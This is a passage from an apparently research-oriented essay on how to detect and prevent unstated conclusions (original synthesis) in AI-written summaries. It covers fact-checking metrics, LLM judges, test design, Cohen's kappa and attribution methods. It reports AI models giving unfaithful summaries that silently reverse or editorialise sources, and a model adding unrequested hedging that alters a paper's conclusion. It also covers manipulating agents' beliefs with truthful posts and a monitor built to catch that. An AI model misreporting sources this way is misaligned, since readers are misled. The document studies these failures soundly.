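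Three short texts about Aldmere show how much these repairs fix. Suppose Aldmere's council closed its two branch libraries in March 2023 and started a mobile library that September.

- **A misordered event:** "Aldmere's council started a mobile library. It then closed its two branches."
- **A stated "therefore":** "Aldmere's council closed its branch libraries in 2023, and therefore fewer of its eleven-year-olds read at the expected standard in 2024."
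- **An implied conclusion:** "Aldmere closed its branch libraries in 2023, and by 2024 fewer of its eleven-year-olds read at the expected standard."

If a splitter keeps only the bare facts, all three texts have a FActScore of 100%. The table gives the results expected from how each repair works, assuming the models make no mistakes.

| Repair | Misordered event | Stated "therefore" | Implied conclusion |
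|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving who is meant (D-FActScore) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Checking the order of events (DoveScore) | Caught | Missed, unless the splitter keeps the causal claim | Missed |
| Listing relations before splitting | Caught, if a word such as "then" marks the order | Caught, if the splitter turns the relation into a claim | Missed |
| Keeping context in each fact | Probably missed | Probably missed | Missed |

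D-FActScore has nothing to correct, because all three texts are about one town. DoveScore gives the text with the misordered event a score of 0, because its only pair of events is in the wrong order, which makes the shuffle degree 1. The other two texts get full marks for order, because the closures did come before the 2024 results.

Listing relations first is the most promising way to preserve the causal claim made by "therefore". It should produce a claim such as "Fewer children read at the expected standard because the council closed the libraries", which a checker can look for in the two reports and not find. This works only if the checker doesn't infer the cause itself, and tests of joint support have the same weakness. Keeping context might preserve the causal claim by accident, but this is less likely because the method aims to add as little as possible.

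None of the repairs catches the implied conclusion. The model might list a time relation for "by 2024", but the resulting claim, that results were lower after the closures, is true. Similarly, a model could keep the contrast in the United Nations sentence as a single claim, "Although the UN aims to maintain peace, there have been 160 wars since its creation." That claim is true whenever both facts are, so the checker should accept it. The claim that needs checking is "The UN has failed to maintain peace", and even careful splitting won't produce it, because the sentence only implies it.

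### Looking for what readers will conclude

Research on half-truths is more relevant to implied conclusions, because a half-truth misleads without being simply false. *Beware of deception* (2023) describes a model that labels claims as true, half-true or false, and a dataset of more than 12,000 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One is a Florida Democratic Party advertisement saying that Rick Scott "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for corporations. PolitiFact rated it half-true, partly because it was unclear whether the education cuts and the tax cuts were causally connected. A splitter that produced one fact about each cut would lose the words "to pay for", which assert that connection.

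*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents TRACER, a system that tries to work out what readers will wrongly conclude from a half-true claim, which the label "half-true" doesn't identify. TRACER compares a claim with the evidence, infers what the claim is meant to suggest, and estimates how much the hidden information matters. Adding it to existing fact-checkers raised their F1 score on half-true claims by up to 16 points.

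TRACER looks mainly for omissions, as do several systems from 2026. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact as a sentence, whereas earlier systems mostly used labels. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that mislead by leaving something out. It finds that missing context is by far the most common problem and that misleading suggestions about cause or time are rare. Those suggestions are also harder to correct, because the rewriter often has to state the implied relation explicitly.

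A test for omissions can still miss an unstated conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model judge all the atomic facts from a news article and a subset of them. The judge decides whether the subset would give readers a "significantly incorrect understanding" of the event. Unlike FActScore, this test considers facts as a group. But the judge gets a list of facts, not the summary's wording, so both United Nations sentences would look the same. A correct conclusion would also pass, even if no source had drawn it.

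A checker that looked for implied conclusions directly would first need to identify what readers are likely to infer. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models can often recover the likely interpretation from a claim and its context, but are much less reliable at identifying how the message misleads. The interpretation matters more here, because a checker can look for it in the sources without identifying which word produced it.

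However, models may not list everything readers infer. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) asked two models to extract stated and implied information from sentences in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. People agreed with most of what the models found but consistently added much more. The models were more cautious than people about implied information in social situations, while people became more cautious with short, factual texts. A model could well find a passage's main implication, as RCMN suggests, and still miss others that some readers would notice.

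Once someone has written the conclusion out, a model can check whether any source establishes it. This needs a separate check because models can infer conclusions that no source establishes. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 14 models accepted rumours more than 65% of the time after reading truthful posts, none of which established the rumour. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when another model reviewed the posts and the first models' reasoning.

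The researchers' remedy, Grounded Monitor, uses a model to label each post by whether it establishes the conclusion in question, only makes it plausible, counts against it, or does none of these. It raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the conclusion but no single post establishes it. It did so for 91.1% of the misleading collections and 4.4% of ordinary reports about the same events. When four models received its assessment, they became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate in deciding which claims to accept.

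The low rate of false alarms came from an easy test, because the ordinary reports hardly promoted the conclusions. A harder test used claims that weren't rumours, with posts arranged to promote them just as strongly. Only 38.8% of those collections contained a post that established the claim, so the monitor would probably raise an alarm for many of the rest. Like any test of single-source support, the monitor doesn't combine posts, so it could also flag harmless sentences that need two posts to support them.

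## Building and validating a test for unstated conclusions

Grounded Monitor can check whether any post establishes a conclusion only after someone supplies that conclusion. A test that applies Wikipedia's ban must include both supplying the conclusion and checking it. Different people must also be able to follow the same steps and leave records that others can compare.

### The steps

1. Choose a passage, usually one to three sentences long, and keep its heading and neighbouring sentences in view.
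2. Write down, as a full sentence, each conclusion that the passage states or would lead a reader to draw.
3. Look in the cited sources for one quotation that states this conclusion about the same subject.
4. If there isn't one, check whether an exemption applies, such as the one for routine calculations. If so, allow the conclusion and stop.
5. Otherwise, search for another reliable source that states the conclusion.
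6. Record whether a cited source states it, another source states it, or the search found none.

The passage has to be long enough to keep the links between its facts. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) made a similar choice in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* when they built SmoothScore, a program that checks AI-written research reports for overconfident conclusions. They instruct a model to copy out each main conclusion in full, in roughly 15 to 80 words, with every qualification and any limit that appears in the heading above it. They also instruct it to remove words such as "However" from the start of a conclusion. A test for unstated conclusions should keep these words, since they may be what implies the conclusion.

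The checker should write down the passage's conclusions before reading the sources, because someone who already knows that the sources don't mention a cause may fail to notice that the passage suggests one. For implied conclusions, it is safer to ask several readers and decide in advance how many must name the same conclusion. Half seems reasonable. The written conclusion also mustn't be stronger than the passage. If the passage suggests that one event contributed to another, and the checker writes that it was the only cause, the passage will fail the test for a claim it doesn't make.

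At step 3, the quotation has to come from one source. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) provides a precedent. In its method for evaluating AI research reports, when a claim cites several sources, a model judge compares it with each source separately.

The checker should also read beyond any quotations in the summary. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. So most of the claims that failed at first had support that the model hadn't quoted.

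The search at step 5 has no natural end, so the checker should set a limit beforehand, such as an hour in named databases and newspapers, and write down where they looked so that someone else can repeat the search. If the search finds nothing, the result is "none found", which is a weaker claim than "none exists".

Keeping the cited sources separate from anything the search turns up also helps. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, the judge gives one verdict on the original citation and another on whether the claim is true. The judge may use extra sources for the second verdict but not to improve the first.

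### A bus and some missed appointments

Suppose an AI-generated summary of life in Aldmere cites two invented sources.

> From a county transport report: In January 2024 the county withdrew the number 12 bus, the only direct service between Aldmere and Stonebridge Hospital.

> From the hospital's annual report: Patients from Aldmere missed 410 outpatient appointments in 2023 and 530 in 2024. Patients often give transport as their reason for missing an appointment.

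The summary reads, "Aldmere lost its only direct bus to Stonebridge Hospital in January 2024. Its residents missed 120 more outpatient appointments that year than in 2023."

The checker takes both sentences as the passage and shows them to five readers. Four of them write something like "Losing the bus made Aldmere's residents miss more appointments." The checker records that conclusion, and also records the stated increase of 120 because neither source contains that number.

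The hospital's remark about transport comes closest to stating the cause, but it covers patients in general and doesn't mention the bus or the increase. Patients may have blamed transport just as often in 2023, when the bus was still running.

The exemption for routine calculations covers the figure of 120, provided that the hospital counted missed appointments the same way in both years, but it doesn't cover the cause. The hospital may have booked more appointments in 2024, in which case residents could have missed more of them without becoming less likely to turn up.

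The checker then spends an hour searching the local newspaper, the county's website and a medical research database. The search turns up a national study which found that people miss more appointments after losing a bus route, but it doesn't count because it isn't about Aldmere.

| Conclusion | Quotation in a cited source | Exemption | Another source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents missed 120 more appointments | None | Routine calculation | No search needed | Allowed |
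| Losing the bus made residents miss more appointments | None (the nearest is about patients in general) | None | None found | No source found |

The writer could fix the summary by moving the information about appointments to a section about the hospital. If a patients' watchdog had published a report blaming the lost bus for the increase in Aldmere, the second row would end with "another source states it". The writer could then state the cause openly and cite the watchdog.

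### Giving the steps to a model

A model judge could do most of this work. Giving it the steps as separate requests is better, because a judge given everything at once can rate the conclusion as reasonable before searching for a quotation.

In the first request, the model reads the passage without the sources and lists its conclusions. In the second, it gets one conclusion and one source, and either copies the words that state the conclusion or answers "none". Ordinary software can then check that the copied words appear in the source. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a script for this when they asked AI tools to quote from research articles, and found that 7 of the 101 quotations from Google's NotebookLM had altered wording. In the third request, the model gets only the conclusion and the quotation, and answers whether the quotation states the conclusion. After that, the judge can apply the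 exemptions and search for other sources.

The wording of the third request matters a good deal. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for AI reports, counts a claim as supported if the text "explicitly states or clearly implies" it, which would allow many conclusions that Wikipedia forbids. It also requires no citation for an author's own findings, which would exempt some of the others. *CompareDR* is stricter, since its judge may combine sources but must "not infer missing premises". A judge of unstated conclusions needs the even stricter instruction that the quotation must make the claim by itself.

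Even with that instruction, a judge may supply the missing reasoning without noticing. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, calls this a gap-filling bias. In one example, a model's solution draws a conclusion from two facts but leaves out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, apparently because the conclusion sounded right. A judge that did the same in the bus case would connect the lost bus with the hospital's remark about transport and pass the summary.

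*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports a larger test in which researchers deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked models to judge whether the answer still followed. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3% of these solutions. According to the paper, passing them is defensible when a reader can work out the missing step. It isn't under Wikipedia's rule, because a source has to supply that step. But these models were small and weren't asked for a quotation. A stronger model that was asked for one might do much better.

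A judge may also accept a quotation just because it is about the right subject. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether four judges could tell when a newer internet standard had replaced the one an answer cited. The judges sometimes mistook an update for a replacement. When they had just the documents' titles, dates and abstracts, they made this mistake only where the two titles were nearly identical. Two texts about Aldmere's buses and the hospital could mislead a judge in a similar way.

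The judges in that study also relied heavily on checks that someone else had apparently done. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it had only the documents, but just 1 when it also received a record that wrongly listed those documents as still in force. When told that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms also returned. It would therefore be unwise to tell a judge of unstated conclusions that an earlier step has "verified" the citations.

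The opposite mistake is to flag ordinary summary. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked models to find violations of Wikipedia's neutrality rule. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called President Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as fact, though it only described the advertisement. A judge given a definition of synthesis could similarly flag every "because", including those taken directly from a source.

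Finally, a judge may avoid the middle option of three. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that could answer that the evidence conflicted but often chose a side anyway. Researchers had them list the evidence for and against each claim first. The judges that wrongly chose a side had usually listed evidence against their own verdict, though two open-weight models had done so in only 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the judge two simpler questions, whether a cited source contains the quotation and whether any other source does, and have software work out the final outcome from the answers.

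A person should still read the source behind any verdict that matters. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models gives editors the same advice, warning that models used to analyse sources "will still sometimes commit original syntheses".

### The nearest existing tests

No published study appears to have tested whether models can apply Wikipedia's ban on original research, or the part of it that covers synthesis, but several studies come close enough to be useful.

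*Wiki-Reliability* (Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper, 2021) presents a dataset built from the warning tags that editors put on Wikipedia articles. For the "Original Research" tag, it contains 19,360 pairs of article versions. Each pair consists of the version in which the tag appeared and the next version without it. The researchers ignored reverted edits, which removes much of the vandalism. Comparing two versions of the same article prevents a program from learning that, say, articles about conspiracy theories tend to have the tag.

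These pairs can't show whether a program recognises synthesis. The tag applies to a whole article, so it doesn't identify the sentence at fault, and editors also use it for invented facts and homemade theories. None of the ten tags in the dataset is specifically for synthesis. An editor may also remove a tag without fixing anything, or rewrite half the article while fixing one sentence. Wong and colleagues left a manual check of the labels to future work.

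They trained simple classifiers on features such as the number of references and the length of unreferenced paragraphs. The highest accuracy for any tag was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Low accuracy isn't surprising for synthesis, because a passage can contain it and still have a reference after every sentence.

The "improper synthesis?" tag would be a better starting point, because it marks a particular passage and comes with an explanation. Researchers could collect the passage, the explanation and the edit that fixed the problem. They would still have to read each case, since some objections are wrong. They also couldn't assume that untagged passages are fine, because editors have never checked most passages for synthesis.

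Ashkinaze and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4 in a role closer to that of a judge. Half of the edits they gave the models were ones that Wikipedia's editors later corrected for bias, and half were the corrected versions. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time. Including Wikipedia's guidelines in the prompt made no significant difference for any model. All three models are far behind current ones, so the score is weak evidence of how well a judge could do today.

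The direction of the mistakes is more useful, because two judges can be equally accurate but err in opposite ways. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many edits biased, while Mistral-Medium called too few. Adding ten examples to the prompt reduced the share of edits that ChatGPT 3.5 labelled as biased from 83% to 59%, so a few examples with known labels may help more than the text of the rule.

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared articles by AI research systems with 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed review for "Good Article" status. They measured verifiability in two ways: how many of Wikipedia's facts the AI article included, and how many of its statements the cited pages supported. The best system scored 67.6% on the second measure. That measure tests attribution, and the benchmark has no separate score for original research.

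SmoothScore comes closest. It checks for conclusions drawn from several pieces of evidence that are stronger or broader than the evidence justifies. One recurring type is "unsupported composition". For example, a report on AI models said that using three efficiency techniques together would keep very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computing in some settings, but none had tested all three together.

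The program collects evidence for and against each conclusion from the cited documents, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. At least 22% of conclusions scored that high in every combination of AI system and question set, and for Gemini Deep Research the share ranged from 85% to 93%.

SmoothScore measures whether the evidence justifies a conclusion, not whether a source has stated it, so these figures aren't rates of synthesis. A well-supported conclusion would get the best score even if the report was the first to draw it. If a report copied a rash conclusion from one source, it could get a bad score because other sources contradicted it, even though copying it isn't synthesis. SmoothScore also uses the report's own words for each conclusion, so it can't write out conclusions that the report only implies.

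### Cases that differ only in the conclusion

A new test needs cases with known answers. The obvious way to make them is to add a conclusion to a sound passage, so that the two versions differ in nothing else. If a judge flags one version and passes the other, the added conclusion must have made the difference.

Shah and colleagues show why one more comparison is necessary. For each answer that cited an outdated document, they wrote an identical answer to the same question about an earlier date, when the document was still in force. In a pilot, the model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were right for their date, because it rejected old documents without comparing the dates.

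The equivalent for unstated conclusions is to keep the passage the same and change the sources. In a simple set about the Eastgate library, the plain passage is "Builders finished the Eastgate library in 1936, and the council closed it in March 2023." The other passage adds "so it had lent books for 87 years". Testing each passage against the local history and the council report, both with and without an extra sentence in the report, gives four cases.

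| Passage | Extra sentence in the council report | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Pass |
| With the conclusion | None | Flag |
| With the conclusion | "The 87-year-old building needed a new roof." | Flag |
| With the conclusion | "Eastgate had lent books for 87 years." | Pass |

A judge that fills gaps in the sources will pass the second case, because new libraries usually start lending soon after they open. One that accepts any quotation on the subject will pass the third, and one that objects to the word "so" will flag the fourth. A judge gets all four right only if it looks for a source that states the conclusion.

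Causes are harder to use in this way. If the plain passage mentions the lost bus and then the missed appointments, many readers will infer the cause even without a "because". Researchers should therefore test the plain version on readers first and drop it as a plain version if those readers draw the conclusion. Such passages can still go into the test as cases of implied conclusions, with a control that separates the two facts.

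A judge should get credit only if it names the conclusion that the researchers added. In the study by Shah and colleagues, three of the four judges complained about roughly two in five correct answers that cited the newer document, but they never called that document out of date. Counting every complaint would have made the judges look much worse at the task than they were. It would also reward a judge for objecting to the wrong thing in a faulty passage.

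The set also has to be fairly large. If a judge answers the same 24 cases before and after a change to the prompt, at least six answers have to change, all in the same direction, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Shah and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 seemed almost unaffected by gaps in the record in their pilot but not in the main test, mostly because the two tests left out different links.

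### Two labellers and Cohen's kappa

Unlike invented cases, passages from real summaries have no known answers, so people need to label them. At least two people should label each passage without knowing which model wrote the summary or how the others labeled it. They also need clear definitions. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked AI tools to mark some statements as a "cross-article synthesis inference" but didn't define the term. Two of the tools produced their own definitions, and both expert reviewers found the labels unclear.

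The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages that both people label in the same way. It is misleading when most passages are innocent, because two people who hardly ever flag anything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person had flagged as many passages as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

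Suppose two people label 200 passages. Each flags 20, and they both flag the same 12. These are illustrative numbers.

| | Second person flags | Second person passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First person flags** | 12 | 8 |
| **First person passes** | 8 | 172 |

They agree on 184 of the 200 passages, so pₒ is 0.92. Each flags 10% and passes 90%, so by chance they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the passages and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That makes pₑ 0.82, and:

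> κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

The raters agreed on only 12 of the 28 passages that at least one of them flagged, or 43%. That figure is a better guide than the 92% agreement to how they would do on a disputed passage.

Kappa can fall even further in real studies. Al Kalbani and colleagues compared AI tools with a published human classification of 102 weather articles as either discussing a subject in depth or only mentioning it. Claude Code agreed with the humans on 68 articles (67%), but its kappa was 0.34. Codex agreed on 36, and its kappa was 0.09.

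The best available comparison for judgments about conclusions is from Singha Roy and colleagues. Two people scored the same 73 conclusions, and their kappa was 0.62 on whether a conclusion was materially misleading. In a test for unstated conclusions, labellers might agree more than this at step 3, because finding a quotation is more clear-cut than weighing evidence. They would probably agree less at step 2, where they have to say what a passage implies. Researchers should calculate kappa separately for the two steps, before the labellers discuss their disagreements, to see which step needs better instructions.

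A third person can settle the remaining disputes. A high kappa shows only that the labellers apply the rule in the same way, and they may share a misreading of Wikipedia's rule, such as treating any "because" as synthesis. It would therefore be sensible to include at least one experienced Wikipedia editor.

These human labels also limit what a judge's score can mean. If two careful people have a kappa of 0.56, a judge that disagrees with one of them on a passage isn't necessarily wrong. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) takes a similar view of model judges that check citations. It compares the judge with reference labels and bounds the remaining error, rather than looking for a better judge.

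### When most sentences are innocent

A judge can do well on matched cases and still be wrong about most of what it flags in real summaries. Suppose 5% of sentences contain an unstated conclusion, and the judge catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. About 73% of its flags would then be wrong. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

In 1,000 sentences, 50 offend and 950 don't. The test catches 35 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950. That makes 130 flags, of which 35 are right, or about 27%. In general:

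> share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of sentences that offend, s is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of innocent sentences that it wrongly flags. The next table keeps the same test and changes only how common the fault is.

| Sentences that offend | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 5% | 27% |
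| 1% | 7% |

The first row shows results for a set of matched pairs, in which half the items contain an unstated conclusion. Researchers could truthfully report that 88% of the judge's flags were right, but an editor who used the same judge on ordinary summaries would find that nearly three in four flags were wrong.

The AI tools that classified the weather articles had the same problem. Claude Code and Codex each found all 18 articles that discussed the subject in depth. But Claude Code also wrongly included 34 of the other 84 articles, and Codex wrongly included 66, so only 35% of Claude Code's selections and 21% of Codex's were right.

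Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching additional offending sentences does. If the test caught every offending sentence but still wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only 34% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught only 70% of offending sentences but wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others, about half of its flags would be correct.

Another option is to give every flagged sentence to a second judge. If the second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 25 of the 35 correct flags and 10 of the 95 incorrect ones, so about 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two judges together would catch only 49% of the offending sentences. Their mistakes also probably wouldn't be independent, because if one model wrongly flags a sentence, another is likely to do the same.

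Validation needs both a random sample of real summaries, labelled by people, and a set of matched cases. The random sample can show how common unstated conclusions are and how often the judge flags sentences that don't contain one. It is a slow way to measure what share of them the judge catches, because if 5% of sentences contain an unstated conclusion, researchers would have to label about 2,000 sentences to find 100 examples. Matched cases supply plenty of examples more quickly, but invented conclusions may be easier to spot than those that models write, so some of the cases should come from real summaries.

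A test can still save work if only 27% of the sentences it flags are bad, compared with 5% of all sentences. The checker reads 130 sentences instead of 1,000 and finds 35 of the 50 bad ones. The other 15 are among the 870 sentences that the test passed, and a checker who read 100 of those at random would expect to find only one or two.

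## Whether to prevent, mark or allow conclusions

A test can find unstated conclusions only after a model has written them. Whoever specifies the summary can act earlier by forbidding conclusions, controlling how the model writes, or requiring a label on any conclusion. They can also allow conclusions, since some readers want them.

### Telling the model not to conclude

The easiest method is to add a line to the prompt. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), which examines how far models rely on the text they receive, includes a tweet-summarising prompt with the instruction "Use only the provided information in the tweets" and another not to introduce information from elsewhere. A model could follow both instructions and still attribute the fall in reading results to Aldmere's library closures, because the prompt contained both facts.

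An instruction meant to prevent unstated conclusions has to mention them, for example, "Don't state or suggest a cause or a judgment unless a single source gives it, and don't join facts with 'so' or 'but' unless a source connects them."

Tests of related instructions have had discouraging results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that warning models against inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would normally accept and the other a conflicting claim. A faithful summary should report whichever claim its document makes.

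Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap with a plain prompt, faithfully summarising 99% of the documents it agreed with but only 67% of the others. Unfaithful summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", inserted words such as "debunked", or added a correction after "however". Some reversed the claim without marking the change. A prompt designed to reduce the problem didn't solve it.

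This experiment measured how often models alter a source's claim, not how often they combine two facts into a new one. But models asked only to report the source added the judgment "debunked", which the source doesn't contain. On subjects where the models had no firm belief, at least 87% of their summaries were faithful with the plain prompt. A ban on conclusions may therefore work better in summaries about a town's libraries than in summaries about vaccines.

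Asking a model to reason before it writes has had mixed effects. In the same experiment, it widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26 to 41 percentage points. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a small gain from a more specific request, which asked models to list the source's three to five most important claims, find evidence for each, and write the summary from that list. Human-written summaries won 68% of faithfulness comparisons with the models' summaries without this request and 65% with it.

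An instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add. But since a similar warning backfired, the specifier should test the instruction on cases with known answers before relying on it.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

A stronger method controls which source text the model is given when it writes each sentence. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The model first copies relevant passages from the sources, often only part of a sentence long. It then sorts them into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence from its group, which becomes the sentence's citation.

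The researchers compared this with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. They had annotators judge whether the citations fully supported each sentence, and timed how long the judgments took.

| Task | Support when citing whole documents | Support when choosing passages first | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising several documents | 89.3% | 79.9% | Fell from 47 to 22 seconds |
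| Answering questions | 87.6% | 94.4% | Fell from 59 to 35 seconds |

The lower support in summaries looks worse than it is, because a short passage can support less than a whole document. Of the 109 sentences that annotators rejected, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence or the next one.

The method is weakest in the connections between sentences. The model sees its earlier sentences as it writes, and in a sample of 113 sentences this made about 30% of them fit together better. In 7% the improvement came from connecting words. Prose needs such words, but a "however" between two well-supported sentences can add a conclusion, and the method doesn't require the model to choose a passage that supports that conclusion.

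*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a newer system that works with claims instead of passages. A model splits every source into atomic claims and copies a quotation for each, and ordinary software then finds the quotation in the source. The system merges claims that mean the same thing, marks those that conflict and selects the most important. The model must end each summary sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used. A verifier then checks the sentence, and each fact in it, against the quotations.

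Annotators found 89% of this system's claims fully supported, compared with 82% for the method of Slobodkin and colleagues and 68% for a model citing longer passages. Checking a claim took 9, 14 and 31 seconds respectively. CAMS summaries also included 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 18% for the ordinary model. In one set of articles about a drug recall, the company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, but investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. The ordinary model's summary included only the supplier, which made the company's account look settled.

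These gains required about eight times as much computing, and a summary took 75 seconds instead of 10. The summaries also covered slightly less of the material.

Guan says the system guarantees that every sentence leads to a particular place in a source, but not that the text there supports the sentence. A sentence can also use several claims, so the one that joins Aldmere's closures and reading results with "and" could cite a quotation for each half and pass every check.

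The identifiers would still help a human checker, because software could list the sentences that have two identifiers and therefore join different claims. A sentence that reports a single claim has only one identifier, even if three sources make that claim. The specifier could go further and allow only one claim per sentence, but the summary would read like a list, and neighbouring sentences could still imply a cause.

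### Revising a finished draft

Revision is easier to add to an existing system, because the model can write as usual and correct the draft afterwards. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes one version, in which the same model receives the source and its own draft, looks for inaccuracies, omissions and "unjustified statements", and rewrites the summary. However, a model that adds an inference while writing may fail to flag it while checking. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* notes this weakness in a similar method, where the checking step depends on the same knowledge as the draft.

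Deleting whatever fails a check can remove a lot of sound material. When Guan applied the CAMS verifier to an ordinary model's summaries, citation precision rose only from 59% to 64%, while the coverage score fell from 0.66 to 0.49. On CAMS's own drafts, the same step raised precision from 77% to 84% and hardly affected citation recall. The system could usually repair those drafts because it had kept the evidence for each claim.

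Deleting a clause can also make a sentence worse. Suppose a draft says, "Reading results fell between 2022 and 2024, although the inspectors changed their test in 2023." If the cited page contains only the results, a reviser might delete everything after the comma. The remaining sentence would match the page, but readers would lose the best reason to doubt the comparison.

Revisers can err in the other direction by adding caution. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra rewrote a paragraph from a research paper about flawed training data. The original said that models trained on the data learn to invent facts, and concluded that known methods of building such datasets don't seem to produce reliable data. The rewrite said that such training "may encourage unsupported generation", added that the flaws alone don't establish this effect, and replaced the conclusion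 with a recommendation for more checks.

The rewrite may be easier to defend, but it no longer reports what the researchers concluded, and it adds a comment about cause and effect. Hedging does not fix an unstated conclusion either, because "the closures may have set back children's reading" needs a source as much as the confident version does. A reviser should make the smallest change that removes the added claim, such as replacing "so" with a full stop, and leave the source's own qualifications unchanged.

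### Labelling the model's own conclusions

The specifier can instead keep the conclusion and tell readers where it came from. A summary of the two Aldmere reports might say:

> The council closed both branch libraries in March 2023 (council report). The share of eleven-year-olds reading at the expected standard fell from 68% in 2022 to 61% in 2024 (inspectors' report). The closures may have contributed to the fall, but this is an inference by the AI system and is not stated in either report. The inference assumes that the two tests were equally hard and that children had used the branches.

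The references are now attached only to the facts, so the conclusion no longer appears to have the backing of the council or the inspectors. Readers can also see that there is an argument and which of its assumptions to question, though they may still lack the knowledge to judge it.

Zahraei and colleagues make a similar distinction when scoring summaries. They accept a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer from the model, but count a judgment mixed into the summary as a failure. Their results also suggest that models won't reliably add such disclaimers unprompted. Training Tulu 3 70B, an open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the share of summaries that silently reversed a claim on sensitive subjects from 6% to 47%, but hardly increased visible hedging.

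Some evidence suggests that showing premises helps readers. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a sentence in an AI answer into claims and displays excerpts that support or contradict each one. The excerpts come from all the sources in the answer, not just those cited in that sentence. Fifteen students each examined one claim with this interface and another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote the claims from memory.

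A judge who didn't know which tool participants had used gave claims rewritten with the new interface an average grade of 4.00, compared with 2.87 for those rewritten with the chatbot. The average grades for faithfulness to the evidence were the same. The study was small, had only one judge, and didn't test a label saying that the system had drawn a conclusion itself. It does suggest people can correct a claim better when they can see the evidence on both sides.

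Labels take up space, and readers may start to ignore them if every paragraph has one. Someone who copies a conclusion into an email may leave out the label. A model can label only the conclusions it identifies as its own, so one that its summary only implies would probably remain unmarked.

### When the task is to conclude

A systematic review collects the trials on a medical question and reports what they show together. Its conclusion may not appear in any of the trials, but readers would have little use for a review without one, so the question is how well models draw such conclusions.

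DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested this with film reviews and clinical trials. An overall verdict shouldn't depend on the order in which someone reads the evidence, but it should change when the evidence does. Shuffling the documents often changed the verdicts. When the researchers removed favourable or unfavourable film reviews, the verdicts usually changed too little. GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.90 with the films' actual scores when it had all the reviews, but at only 0.68 with the balance of opinion in the altered sets.

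To fix this, they generated several summaries, estimated the correct overall verdict separately, and chose the summary that matched it best. If none matched, the system could decline to answer. The method raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.88 for PRIMERA, an older model, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4. It requires an independent estimate of the answer, which is easy to get for film reviews by counting the favourable ones, but much harder for most questions.

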